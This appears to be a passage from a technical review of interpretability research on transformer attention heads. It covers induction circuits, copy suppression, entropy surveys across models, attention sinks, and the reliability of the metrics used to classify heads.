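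The toy model does not search for content, because its attention scores belong to fixed positions. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on associative recall, which such models usually solve with an induction head. The ability again appeared suddenly, and the delay grew with the number of pairs in the context with an exponent of 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. They suspect that the exponent is so high because two sharp attention patterns have to develop together. Repeating the queried key within the context made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across examples up to twice as soon, even on test data without repeats. Too much repetition led to poor generalisation. When a key occurs several times, a model can often succeed by giving the most frequent value in the context, without finding the match.

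## Circuit analysis: how a head finds and copies recurring content

Models that learn associative recall seem to need two sharp attention patterns at once. Circuit analysis, which traces one behaviour through the weights of particular heads, suggests why. Researchers have most fully traced how models complete a repeated pair. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. An ordinary attention head cannot do this alone, because its logit for two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, and the vector at B initially contains no information about the token before it.

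### The induction circuit on six tokens

Suppose the text so far is "said Marta Kowalska left when Marta", with one token per word, so that A is "Marta" and B is "Kowalska". At "Kowalska", a previous-token head in an early layer puts nearly all its attention weight on "Marta", one position back. It writes the identity of "Marta" into the residual stream at "Kowalska", using different dimensions from those that hold "Kowalska" itself. The vector there now also encodes that the previous token was "Marta". The head records the previous token in the same way at all the other positions.

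The induction head is in a later layer and attends from the second "Marta". Its query encodes the current token, but its keys come from the marks, so the query for "Marta" matches only the key at "Kowalska". Elhage and colleagues, who described the circuit in 2021, call this K-composition because the output of one head enters the keys of another. Softmax then turns the difference in attention logits into a peak. If the attention logit is 6 at "Kowalska" and 0 at the other five positions, "Kowalska" gets a weight of 0.988 and the normalised entropy is about 0.05. In a longer text, the same weight requires a larger difference. The OV circuit then uses the identity of "Kowalska", not the mark, to raise its logit as the next token.

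The low entropy arises at the softmax step, but the OV circuit makes the head a copier. Reversing the sign of the head's output matrix would leave its attention weights and entropy at this query unchanged, but the head would then lower the logit for "Kowalska" instead of raising it.

The previous-token head is at least as sharp as the induction head, and it also copies token information from one position to another. But it writes this information into dimensions used to compute keys in later layers, and those dimensions need not directly affect the next-token prediction. The head can therefore be essential to copying without itself raising the output score of the token it attends to.

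At "left", the induction head has no earlier occurrence to match. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads then attend to the first token, a special start marker. The value vector there is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The researchers therefore plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, which shows how much information the head moves from each position.

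Varre and colleagues measured this resting behaviour in small two-layer transformers trained on an induction task. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the start marker more than 0.9 of its attention, on average, at positions where no informed prediction is possible. Such a head is sharp at nearly every query but copies only at some of them.

The mean entropy of an induction head therefore depends heavily on how it attends when it isn't copying. Suppose a tenth of the queries in a text have a match, and the head's normalised entropy at those queries is 0.05. If the head attends just as sharply to the first token at the other queries, its mean entropy is also 0.05. If it spreads its attention at those other queries, with an entropy of 0.8, its mean is about 0.73, and a survey that sorts heads by mean entropy would class it as broad.

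### How good the evidence for the circuit is

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in a two-layer attention-only model. When they ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of the language is no help, the heads still attended to the right places. They then checked the weights. In theory, the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head should favour identical tokens, and the OV circuit should copy. Both properties should show up as positive eigenvalues, and for all the induction heads, both sets of eigenvalues were almost entirely positive.

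They ask whether this check is circular, since they first picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. They answer that strong composition does not imply positive eigenvalues, or anything about the OV circuit. This seems right. They later corrected their diagram of composition between heads because of a software bug. The corrected version still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

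The main limit of this work is that it studies models without MLP layers. In a standard transformer, these layers process each position separately and hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the work to 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Because weights are much harder to analyse in models with MLP layers, they define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, then look for signs that the mechanism is the same as in attention-only models.

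In one experiment, they changed the architecture so that each key is a learned blend of the key at its own position and the key at the position before. This supplies the one-step shift that otherwise requires a previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally gain little from a longer context, then improved sharply at using it, and models with two or more layers improved earlier in training than usual. The shift therefore seems to be what one-layer models were missing.

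Olsson and colleagues also argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they measure by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They rate their evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large ones, where they ablated no heads. The narrower claim that induction heads exist and copy in large models is better supported.

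In a replication published as a comment on the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much of each head's behaviour the simple description captures. Redwood replaced a head's attention pattern in two-layer attention-only models with an idealised one, and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from ablating the head. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference. For the induction head, a pattern that attends only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent. The simple description therefore accounts for nearly all of the previous-token head's effect on loss, but misses about a third of the induction head's effect even in these tiny models.

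Two sharp patterns that depend on each other should appear at about the same time. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that they did in a small transformer trained on a matching task. At training step 120, every head had negligible scores. By step 200, when the loss had dropped, the first-layer heads had specialised as previous-token heads and the second-layer heads as induction heads.

The same behaviour can also come from a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of one in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. In this mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The attention pattern is the same, but the head finds B by its position rather than by information an earlier head wrote there.

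Sharp attention can also cause gradient-based attribution, a common research method, to miss half the circuit. The method scores each part of the input by how much a tiny change in it would alter the output. The slope of an attention weight w with respect to its own logit is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only 0.012 at 0.988. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head's attention is sharp, the method gives a low score to the token before the attended one, even though that token determined where the head attended.

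### The tests for an induction head

The prefix-matching score measures whether a head attends to the right place. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives an explicit version. The input is a start marker, then N = 50 random tokens, then the same 50 tokens again. If a(t, j) is the weight that query position t gives to key position j, the score is

PM = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(t, t − N + 1), summed over t from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

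and the paper averages it over 40 sequences. The position t − N + 1 holds the token that followed the first occurrence of the current one, so a head that always puts all its weight there scores 1.

Random tokens help distinguish induction heads from heads that copy without matching anything. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise their predicted probability. On ordinary text, such a head could be mistaken for an induction head. This is less likely with random tokens, because no token is a more plausible continuation than any other.

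A high score requires sharp attention at the queries being scored. With 76 positions visible, a head that gives the target 0.94 of its attention weight has a normalised entropy of at most 0.11 at that query, and a head that gives it 0.75 has at most 0.38. But the score covers only queries inside a repeat, so it does not determine the head's mean entropy on ordinary text.

The copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses direct logit attribution, which passes the head's output straight to the model's output layer and measures the effect on that token's logit. This leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

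The third test takes the full OV matrix, the token-by-token table described earlier, and divides the sum of its eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, about 0 for random weights, and −1 if all are negative. Eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 give 0.67. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which helps explain why the two ways of spotting a copying head tend to agree. The table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, but a typical head works in only 64 dimensions, so the nonzero eigenvalues can be computed from a 64-by-64 matrix. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that this ratio agreed well with the copying score.

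They report both behavioural scores for three heads in their largest model, which has 40 layers.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Of the three heads, the one with the highest copying score has the lowest prefix-matching score. The translation head attends reliably to the right token but barely promotes it directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first. Because the three heads were hand-picked, they show only that a head with a higher copying score doesn't always have a higher prefix-matching score.

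*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* scored all 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prefix matching and direct copying. Seven heads were above the 95th percentile on both scores, and the study called these induction heads. About 51 heads pass each cut-off, so if the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance. Seven is more than that, but over 40 of the strongest prefix matchers are still not among the strongest direct copiers. The cut-off is strict, so a head that misses it may still copy a good deal.

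*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* skips the second test and identifies induction heads as the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. These could include heads that attend to the right token but suppress it or don't copy it.

The prefix-matching score also has flaws. With two copies of 50 tokens, the target always lies 49 positions back, so a head that attended 49 positions back regardless of content would get a perfect score. Such a head is unlikely, and varying the length of the repeat would expose it. More seriously, models can copy while scoring low. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with a penalty on prefix matching. Some still learned to repeat random sequences by attending to positions one step away from the expected ones. Presumably other heads had already moved the needed token to a neighbouring position.

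*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) separately scores a related pattern, which it calls anti-induction, where the head attends from the second A to the first A instead of to B. Other researchers use the same term for heads that attend to B and lower its logit.

### Copy suppression

The best-studied suppression head is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7). *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes its behaviour in three steps. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers first favour "love" as the next token, then L10H7 attends back to "love", and finally it lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". More generally, the head finds recurring content by attending to earlier occurrences of the token that the model is about to predict, but it suppresses that token instead of copying it.

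McDougall and colleagues used the OV circuit's weights to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the logits of all tokens. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. In real text, the figure was 78.24 per cent for pairs with an attention weight above 0.1.

The second figure concerns the QK circuit. The test compared a query built from each token's output vector, which stands for "about to predict this token", with keys for every token in the vocabulary. In 95.72 per cent of cases, that same token's key had the highest attention logit. The match was much less reliable when the query was built from the token's input representation. So the head responds mainly to what the model is predicting and less to the token at the query position. An induction head, by contrast, builds its query from the current token.

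The third figure, 76.9 per cent, is the share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains. McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's direct output except its suppression of attended tokens, which they kept only for the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The share explained is 1 − D₁/D₂, where D₁ is the average change after this partial removal and D₂ is the average change after removing the head's direct effect altogether.

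That figure depends on the measure used. Copy suppression explains 82 per cent by net change in the model's loss, but only 45 per cent by absolute change. The separate OV and QK versions of the procedure also preserve more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a figure above 50 per cent is not distinctive in itself, although L10H7 scores highest of all these heads. A stricter test, which recalculated attention from the predicted token alone, recovered only 25 per cent, or 61 per cent after adjustments that include counting related words. Copy suppression therefore seems to explain what the head writes more completely than where it attends.

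L10H7 isn't especially focused on its targets, either. In the 5 per cent of cases where it helped most, the two tokens it attended to most, excluding the start marker, received an average weight of 0.21. This average doesn't determine the head's entropy, which also depends on where the rest of the weight goes. If two tokens among 500 each get 0.21, the normalised entropy is 0.16 when the rest goes to the start marker and 0.74 when it spreads evenly over the other positions.

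L10H7 also ranked first on a test that uses repeated random tokens to measure how strongly a head suppresses the token induction would predict. The sign of the OV circuit distinguishes such a head from one that copies, which neither a prefix-matching score nor an entropy score can do alone. Suppression seems useful, since L10H7 lowers the model's average loss and makes it less overconfident.

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK analysis on GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most strongly opposed the right answer on a separate name-completion task. They found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia family of language models, and they have no mechanistic account of it in larger models.

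### Matching more than one exact token

Many heads match tokens that are related but not identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for browsing attention heads and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. It finds that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely, which the paper calls fuzzy induction. Some fuzzy heads match words across languages, and others match antonyms, the first items of two lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

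Luger and colleagues use the example of a head that follows rhyme. When one line of a poem ends in "dream" and a later one ends in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". They broke the attention score down into features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that represent recognisable properties. The main feature on the query side was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main one on the key side was a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit worked as it does in literal induction, reading a line break and promoting a line break, so all the fuzziness was in the QK circuit.

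This fits the six-token example, where matching and copying are separate steps. But this is only one head, and the translation head of 2022 differs because its output has to be in a different language from the token it attends to. The order of the layers may not be general either. In the 40-layer model of Olsson and colleagues, the translation head was in layer 7 and the literal copying head in layer 21.

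Fuzzy matching tends to give several good candidates, so attention may be less concentrated. The pattern-matching head, which scored 0.94 on random repeats, put about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct positions when the task was to find earlier lines built on the same template. A low prefix-matching score is no evidence against fuzzy induction, because the score counts only exact matches. Luger and colleagues make the same point about their induction score, which measures attention to exact matches in ordinary text.

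Other induction heads match more than one token of context. In the Redwood replication, adding two-token matches to the idealised pattern recovered another 10 per cent of the loss difference. The extra composition in the corrected diagram of Elhage and colleagues is consistent with this, since a head that attends to the last several tokens can record more context to match. They also mention two-layer models in which one head attends a bit further back than the previous token, presumably to allow these longer matches.

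Longer matches should make attention sharper. Suppose "Marta" has occurred four times in a text of 1,000 tokens, with a different surname each time. A head that matches one token spreads its weight evenly over the four surnames, for a normalised entropy of 0.20, and promotes all four. If only one of those surnames followed "Doctor Marta", and the current text also ends in "Doctor Marta", a head that matches two tokens can put nearly all its weight on that surname, bringing its entropy close to zero. In this example, lower entropy goes with a better copy because the one-token match was ambiguous.

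### Content or position

Sharp heads that match content and sharp heads that follow position can have identical entropies. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a measure that may tell them apart. It applies to models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. The attention logit then splits into two terms, one that compares content regardless of distance and one that changes with the distance Δ. If G is the matrix behind the first term and P(Δ) the matrix behind the second, the measure is

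ρ = the average of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G‖² over the distances Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length,

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. If ρ is zero, the head's logits do not depend on distance at any of the distances in the average, whatever the input.

An induction head should have a low ρ, since a match is equally good whether it lies 10 tokens back or 1,000. Bento calculated ρ from the weights of four models and compared it with induction scores on repeated random sequences.

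| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlations are substantial, given that ρ is computed without any text. They also make it less likely that high induction scores come from heads that just attend at a fixed distance, because those heads would need a sizeable position term. But ρ alone is a poor detector of induction heads. Finding the ten strongest in Mistral-7B by ρ would mean searching about 300 of its 1,024 heads.

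Bento describes low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. It is clearly not sufficient, because ρ does not measure the OV circuit, and a head that always attends to the start marker because of its content could also have a low ρ. The evidence that low ρ is necessary is so far a pattern in four models. The pattern need not hold in GPT-2, where pointer arithmetic lets an induction head use positions stored in the residual stream. ρ also measures what a head's weights allow, so the attention of a head with a high ρ may still not depend on position in a given text.

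The measure does not capture entropy, but the two could be used together. A previous-token head should have low entropy and a high ρ, while an induction head should have a low ρ, and low entropy wherever it finds a match. This is still a conjecture, because Bento compares ρ only with induction scores.

### From one head to a class of heads

Circuit analysis can show what a head's queries match and what the head writes when it attends. Adding ablation can show how much of the head's effect this explains. Even for a single head, the analysis can easily go wrong if the test inputs are too narrow. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head known for helping the model keep track of line width. On ordinary text, it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for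 years from 1000 to 1986. The earlier analysis had given no sign of this limit.

Another head in the same study gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" when processing "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The word "a" is uninformative by itself, but the text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08. A peak on an uninformative token therefore isn't proof that the head is idle, because that position may hold content from elsewhere in the text.

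Findings about individual heads do not generalize to sharp heads as a class, mainly because researchers choose heads for what they do, such as completing repeats or opposing the right answer, and then describe their attention. This method can show that many copying heads are sharp when they copy, but finding what share of sharp heads copy requires starting from all the heads in a model. Suppose 100 of the 1,024 heads in the Llama model had low mean entropy, including all seven induction heads. The other 93 might include previous-token heads, heads that attend mostly to the first token, suppressors, and copiers that find their target in some other way. Studying the seven induction heads would not show how many there were of each.

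## Surveys of whole models: what low-entropy heads turn out to do

A survey of a whole model can also find sharp heads that don't copy. But the studies that measure every head test for few functions, and the study with the best test of copying covers only heads that already matter for completing repeated text.

### What the sharpest heads attend to

*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) covered all 144 of BERT's heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long. Its broad heads typically put no more than a tenth of their attention on any one token. This implies an entropy of at least ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is 0.47 of the maximum for 128 tokens. A head can therefore count as broad with slightly lower relative entropy than the average induction head in the protein models.

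Broad attention can serve a purpose. In BERT's last layer, attention from the marker that opens the input had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, or 80% of the maximum. BERT uses the vector at that marker to judge whether the second of two paragraphs follows the first, so it has to draw on the whole input.

Among the most focused heads, four gave more than half their attention to the previous token and five gave more than half to the next one. Other heads followed grammar. In one, direct objects attended most to their verbs 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for a rule that always picks the word at the best fixed distance. This accuracy depends only on which word gets the largest weight, so it doesn't measure how sharp the head is. The study didn't test for copying.

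The protein study does test for copying. Pomerants and colleagues measured average normalised entropy because fixed-distance and induction heads typically have lower entropy than other heads. Their averages only partly support this. Weighted by group size, the mean entropy across fixed-distance, induction and amino-acid heads is 0.46 for the 149 heads in ESM-3 and 0.44 for the 102 in ESM-C. The induction heads, at 0.54 and 0.50, are above the mean in both models because the much sharper fixed-distance heads make up more than 60 per cent of each sample. In a protein of 300 amino acids, the ESM-3 averages are equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 6 positions for the fixed-distance heads, 21 for the induction heads and 79 for the amino-acid heads.

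Other measures separate the two sharper groups much better than entropy does. The table gives the values for ESM-3 first and ESM-C second.

| Group of heads | Number of heads | Relative position | Context sensitivity | Share of the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance from the query | 99 / 62 | 0.992 / 0.987 | 0.080 / 0.086 | 0.288 / 0.297 |
| Induction | 7 / 12 | 0.667 / 0.696 | 0.761 / 0.759 | 0.462 / 0.322 |
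| Drawn to particular amino acids | 43 / 28 | 0.817 / 0.751 | 0.283 / 0.292 | 0.193 / 0.215 |

The relative-position score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the distance from each query to the position it attends to most, with distances measured as a fraction of the protein's length. Fixed-distance heads score very close to 1. Induction heads score 0.667, and a head that picked positions at random would score about 0.59, so induction heads have almost no preferred distance. Context sensitivity is the KL divergence between a head's attention on the original protein and its attention on an altered version. It is more than eight times as high for induction heads as for fixed-distance heads, which attend to the same places whatever the amino acids are. The last column compares the length of a head's output vector with that of its layer's whole attention update, at positions inside repeats.

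The two groups also act at different stages. Pomerants and colleagues estimated that in ESM-3, an induction head's average direct influence on the final prediction was about 16 times that of a fixed-distance head. The fixed-distance heads, which occur in all layers, act mainly through the MLP layers and the induction heads. They supply local context that helps align the two copies of a repeat, much as previous-token heads do in language models.

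Sharper attention inside repeats is a good sign of an induction head, but some other heads also show it. Pomerants and colleagues flagged unusually high values in 13 of the amino-acid heads in ESM-3 and 3 of those in ESM-C. One of the three ESM-C heads scored 1.24, higher than that model's average induction head, which scored 0.86.

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* studies the language model described earlier that runs the same layers several times. The head it names as the clearest specialist gives the previous token an average weight of 0.878 and has an entropy of 0.298 nats. If that weight were exactly 0.878 at every query, the entropy would be at least 0.37 nats, so the head must attend almost wholly to the previous token at most queries and somewhere else at a few. Its attention is largely determined by position, as in the sharpest group in the protein models.

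### A class or the tail of a continuum

A histogram of entropy over all the heads in a model should have two peaks if sharp heads are a distinct class, or one peak with a tail of sharp heads if sharpness is a matter of degree.

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* classed 2 of 100 heads as sharp, 7 as broad and 86 as general, which looks more like a tail. Mean entropy was 3.00 nats on the first pass through the layers, equivalent to an even spread over about 20 positions, and stayed between 2.77 and 3.00 on later passes. But these counts could hide a valley in the distribution, because the general class covers entropies equivalent to even spreads over about 3 to 55 positions. The 100 heads also come only from the five layers that the model reuses, and its other six layers have 120 more.

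The paper's summary gives different counts, with 14 previous-token heads instead of 3, 11 current-token heads instead of 2, and 8 broad heads instead of 7. It doesn't explain the difference. The summary may use looser cut-offs. If so, many heads lie just beyond the stricter cut-offs, as one would expect in a continuum. One of the two counts could also be wrong.

Pomerants and colleagues grouped the heads by nine measures, including entropy, using k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of groups. A standard index of how well separated the groups are was highest with three groups for ESM-3. For ESM-C, it was highest with two, though three came close. With only two groups, k-means tended to merge the fixed-distance heads, which have the lowest entropy of the three types, with the amino-acid heads, which have the highest. The strongest division in the data was therefore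 between induction heads and the other two types.

They also report that the groups differ significantly on every measure (p < 0.01). This is weak evidence that the groups are real, because the algorithm used the same measures to form them. Splitting one continuous cloud of points into three would also produce significantly different averages. Better evidence is that the groups match attention patterns the researchers had already found by eye, and that similar groups appear in both models.

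The sample limits what the study can show about sharp heads in general. Pomerants and colleagues estimated how much each component contributes to completing imperfect repeats, built circuits from the highest-ranked ones in five separate runs, and kept the heads that appeared in at least four. That leaves out 87 per cent of the heads in ESM-3 and 84 per cent in ESM-C, and the sharp heads among those could do something else.

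In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues plotted the distribution of average entropy over all the heads in the ordinary language models Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used such distributions to compare models, not to look for groups of heads. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions hardly changed any of the distributions they measured. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the distributions were similar from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but at 14 billion most, including the entropy distribution, looked different. The shape found at one size may therefore not hold at another. Training data may matter too, since two entropy groups have been reported in experiments with pretraining on procedurally generated data.

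Current evidence suggests that low entropy doesn't identify heads with a particular function in trained models. Low-entropy heads include previous-token heads, other fixed-distance heads and some heads that follow grammar, while the average induction head in the protein models has entropy near the middle of the range. Researchers find clearer groups when they measure what a head responds to, such as its sensitivity to context, or where it attends.

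### Attention sinks

The clearest two-hump distribution in these surveys is in how much attention heads give to the first token. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) computed the average weight on the first token and the average entropy in nats for every head in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Most heads gave the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80% of it.

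Attention sinks are the main reason that a low-entropy head may not be doing anything useful. A head that always attends to a sink writes much the same small vector at every query. In BERT, the marker that separates passages acts as a sink, and it received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. The marker occurs twice in a typical passage, and evenly spread attention would give both occurrences together only about 1/64 of the total.

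*What Does BERT Look At?* suggests that attending to the separator lets a head do nothing when its function doesn't apply. For example, the head that links direct objects to verbs attends mostly to the separator when the current word isn't a noun. The paper tested this idea by calculating how much a small change in each attention weight would alter the model's loss. From layer 5 onwards, attention to the separator was high, but changing it had very little effect on the loss. Softmax saturation doesn't explain this result, because the calculation varies the attention weights directly, not the logits.

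In BLOOM-1b7, which has 384 heads, Schallon counted 136 that gave the first token between 0.50 and 0.95 of their attention and 3 that gave it more than 0.95. Another 3 had low entropy without being sinks, and Schallon classed the remaining 242 as healthy. Only the 3 strongest sinks had near-zero entropy. With 100 visible positions, a head's normalised entropy can be at most 0.09 if it gives the first token 0.95 of its attention, 0.31 if it gives 0.8, and 0.65 if it gives 0.5. An entropy cut-off therefore catches the strongest sinks but can miss many of the others. In the recurrent transformer, too, a head with 0.8 of its attention on the first token could have an entropy of up to 1.9 nats at the training length of 1,024 tokens, so the 86 general heads may include sinks.

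Some heads fall between the two humps. Schallon's paper lists 18 heads, one from each of 18 layers, whose first-token weights lie between 0.166 and 0.666. Several are close to the 0.50 threshold, even though Schallon argues that moving it to 0.40 or 0.60 would hardly change the classification. These 18 are only about 5 per cent of the heads, so the two-hump description still holds approximately.

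The sinks in BLOOM are concentrated in particular heads. In the two smaller models, which have 16 heads per layer, they occur mostly in heads 9 to 15, counting from 0. Schallon attributes this to ALiBi, the scheme that penalises distant positions, and describes the affected heads as having the steepest penalties. But the paper's own table shows that they have the mildest. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.71 for head 0 and 0.39 for head 15. Since ALiBi penalises distance from the query, the first token usually has the largest penalty. A more likely explanation is that ALiBi stops the low-numbered heads from attending to the first token once the text is long, while the high-numbered heads can still use it as a sink, as heads do in models without ALiBi.

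ALiBi's distance penalty can also make a head sharp without any learning. If the content of the text had no effect on head 0, the penalty alone would make its attention about as concentrated as an even spread over four positions. In a text of 1,000 tokens, its normalised entropy would be 0.20.

### Whether sink heads are inert

Schallon describes the sink heads as dormant and the three most extreme ones as functionally inert. To test this, Schallon tried to revive 108 heads in BLOOM-1b7 by giving them new random query, key and value weights and training only those heads. Their output weights were set to zero so that they would add nothing to the model's computation at first. By the third pass through the training text, all 108 counted as healthy. A second round on 39 more heads brought the total number of healthy heads to 379 of 384.

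This recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because a head counts as healthy if it gives the first token no more than half its attention, and a head with random weights would probably pass that test before any training. The results for the whole model were mixed. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 varied prompts. Repeating the first round with ordinary web text lowered perplexity on other web text from 32.42 to 29.30 but again raised it on the varied prompts. Training that many weights on one kind of text could produce this pattern whether or not the revived heads had been dormant.

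Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the heads were inert. Schallon reset 126 heads (112 sinks and 14 healthy heads). Their output weights started at zero, so the model was initially running, in effect, without a third of its heads. Perplexity on the training text rose from 16.99 to 19.25. This increase is small for so many heads, which suggests that most of them did little, but the experiment can't show whether the sinks or the healthy heads caused it.

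Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran a much broader test on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored every head on six signs of inactivity: a high average weight on the first token, low average entropy, a short value vector at the first token, short value vectors on average, a short output vector at the last token, and short output vectors on average. Dividing each score by the average for the head's layer gave six more scores, or 12 in all. They then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They varied the cut-off for selecting heads, turning off up to 30 per cent of them.

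Using the weight on the first token, they could switch off an average of 4.61 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model, they could switch off 12.18 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the other scores, because the best of 11 was chosen after the fact, but the difference is large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 8.56 and 17.11 per cent.

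These heads are dispensable only for particular inputs. The method chooses a new set for each input, so a head can be off for one question and on for the next. It also saves no computation, because it must compute a head's output to tell that the output is small. The test covers only one prediction per question, and in longer generation, switching off the wrong head once could spoil everything that follows.

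The study repeated the test on PIQA (questions about everyday physics) and WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns). The table shows the average share of heads that could be switched off on each benchmark and the number of models on which each type of score did best.

| Benchmark | Heads off, by first-token weight | Heads off, by best other score | Head output best | Value vectors best | First-token weight best | Entropy best |
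|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Entropy was never the best score in the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, while some measure of the head's output was best in 25. Entropy may not always have done badly, but there is good reason to expect it to do worse than measures of output. A cut-off on entropy selects previous-token heads along with sinks, because both have sharp attention. But a previous-token head typically writes a large vector that later layers use, while a sink head writes almost nothing. Measuring the output directly avoids this confusion. It can also find inactive heads with broad attention, if the vectors they average are short or cancel out.

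Sandoval-Segura and colleagues considered counting very high entropy as a sign of inactivity too. They decided against it because heads in early layers tend to have broad attention and early layers tend to be important.

The overlap between scores leaves it unclear how many low-entropy heads are sinks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set each cut-off to select about 10 per cent of heads, or roughly 100. Fewer than a fifth of the heads selected for low entropy were also selected for their weight on the first token, where chance alone would give a tenth. This could mean that many of the model's sharpest heads attend to something else. It could also mean that sinks are common, since both sets could then consist largely of sinks and still share few members. The second explanation is quite possible, because Schallon cites earlier work in which more than 70 per cent of heads showed some sink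 behaviour towards the first token.

### Ranking heads without the first token

One remedy is to exclude the first token, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 and recompute the entropy. This removes the false positives, but it also changes the ranking in other ways. The table below illustrates this with 1,000 visible positions. The first two heads put 0.95 of their attention on one position at every query and spread the rest evenly. The previous-token head does the same with 0.90.

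| Head | Normalised entropy with the first token | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Always attends to the first token | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Induction head with a match at a tenth of queries, otherwise on the first token | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Previous-token head | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Even spread over 100 later positions | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The induction head and the pure sink tie as the sharpest heads when the first token is included, but both look broader than a head that attends to 100 positions when it is left out. The induction head is resting at nine-tenths of queries, with only 0.05 of its attention outside the first token. Rescaling turns that 0.05 into a full distribution, and these queries then dominate the average. Leaving out the first token would therefore remove sinks from a list of sharp heads, but it could also remove copying heads.

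The position of attention sinks also differs between models. On a sample question, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B used the first token, Qwen2.5-7B tended to use the second, and OLMo-2-7B used two tokens, one of them further into the text. To select 15 per cent of heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B by first-token weight, they needed a cut-off of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA. Removing one fixed position from every model would leave many sinks in place, and the result would depend on the text.

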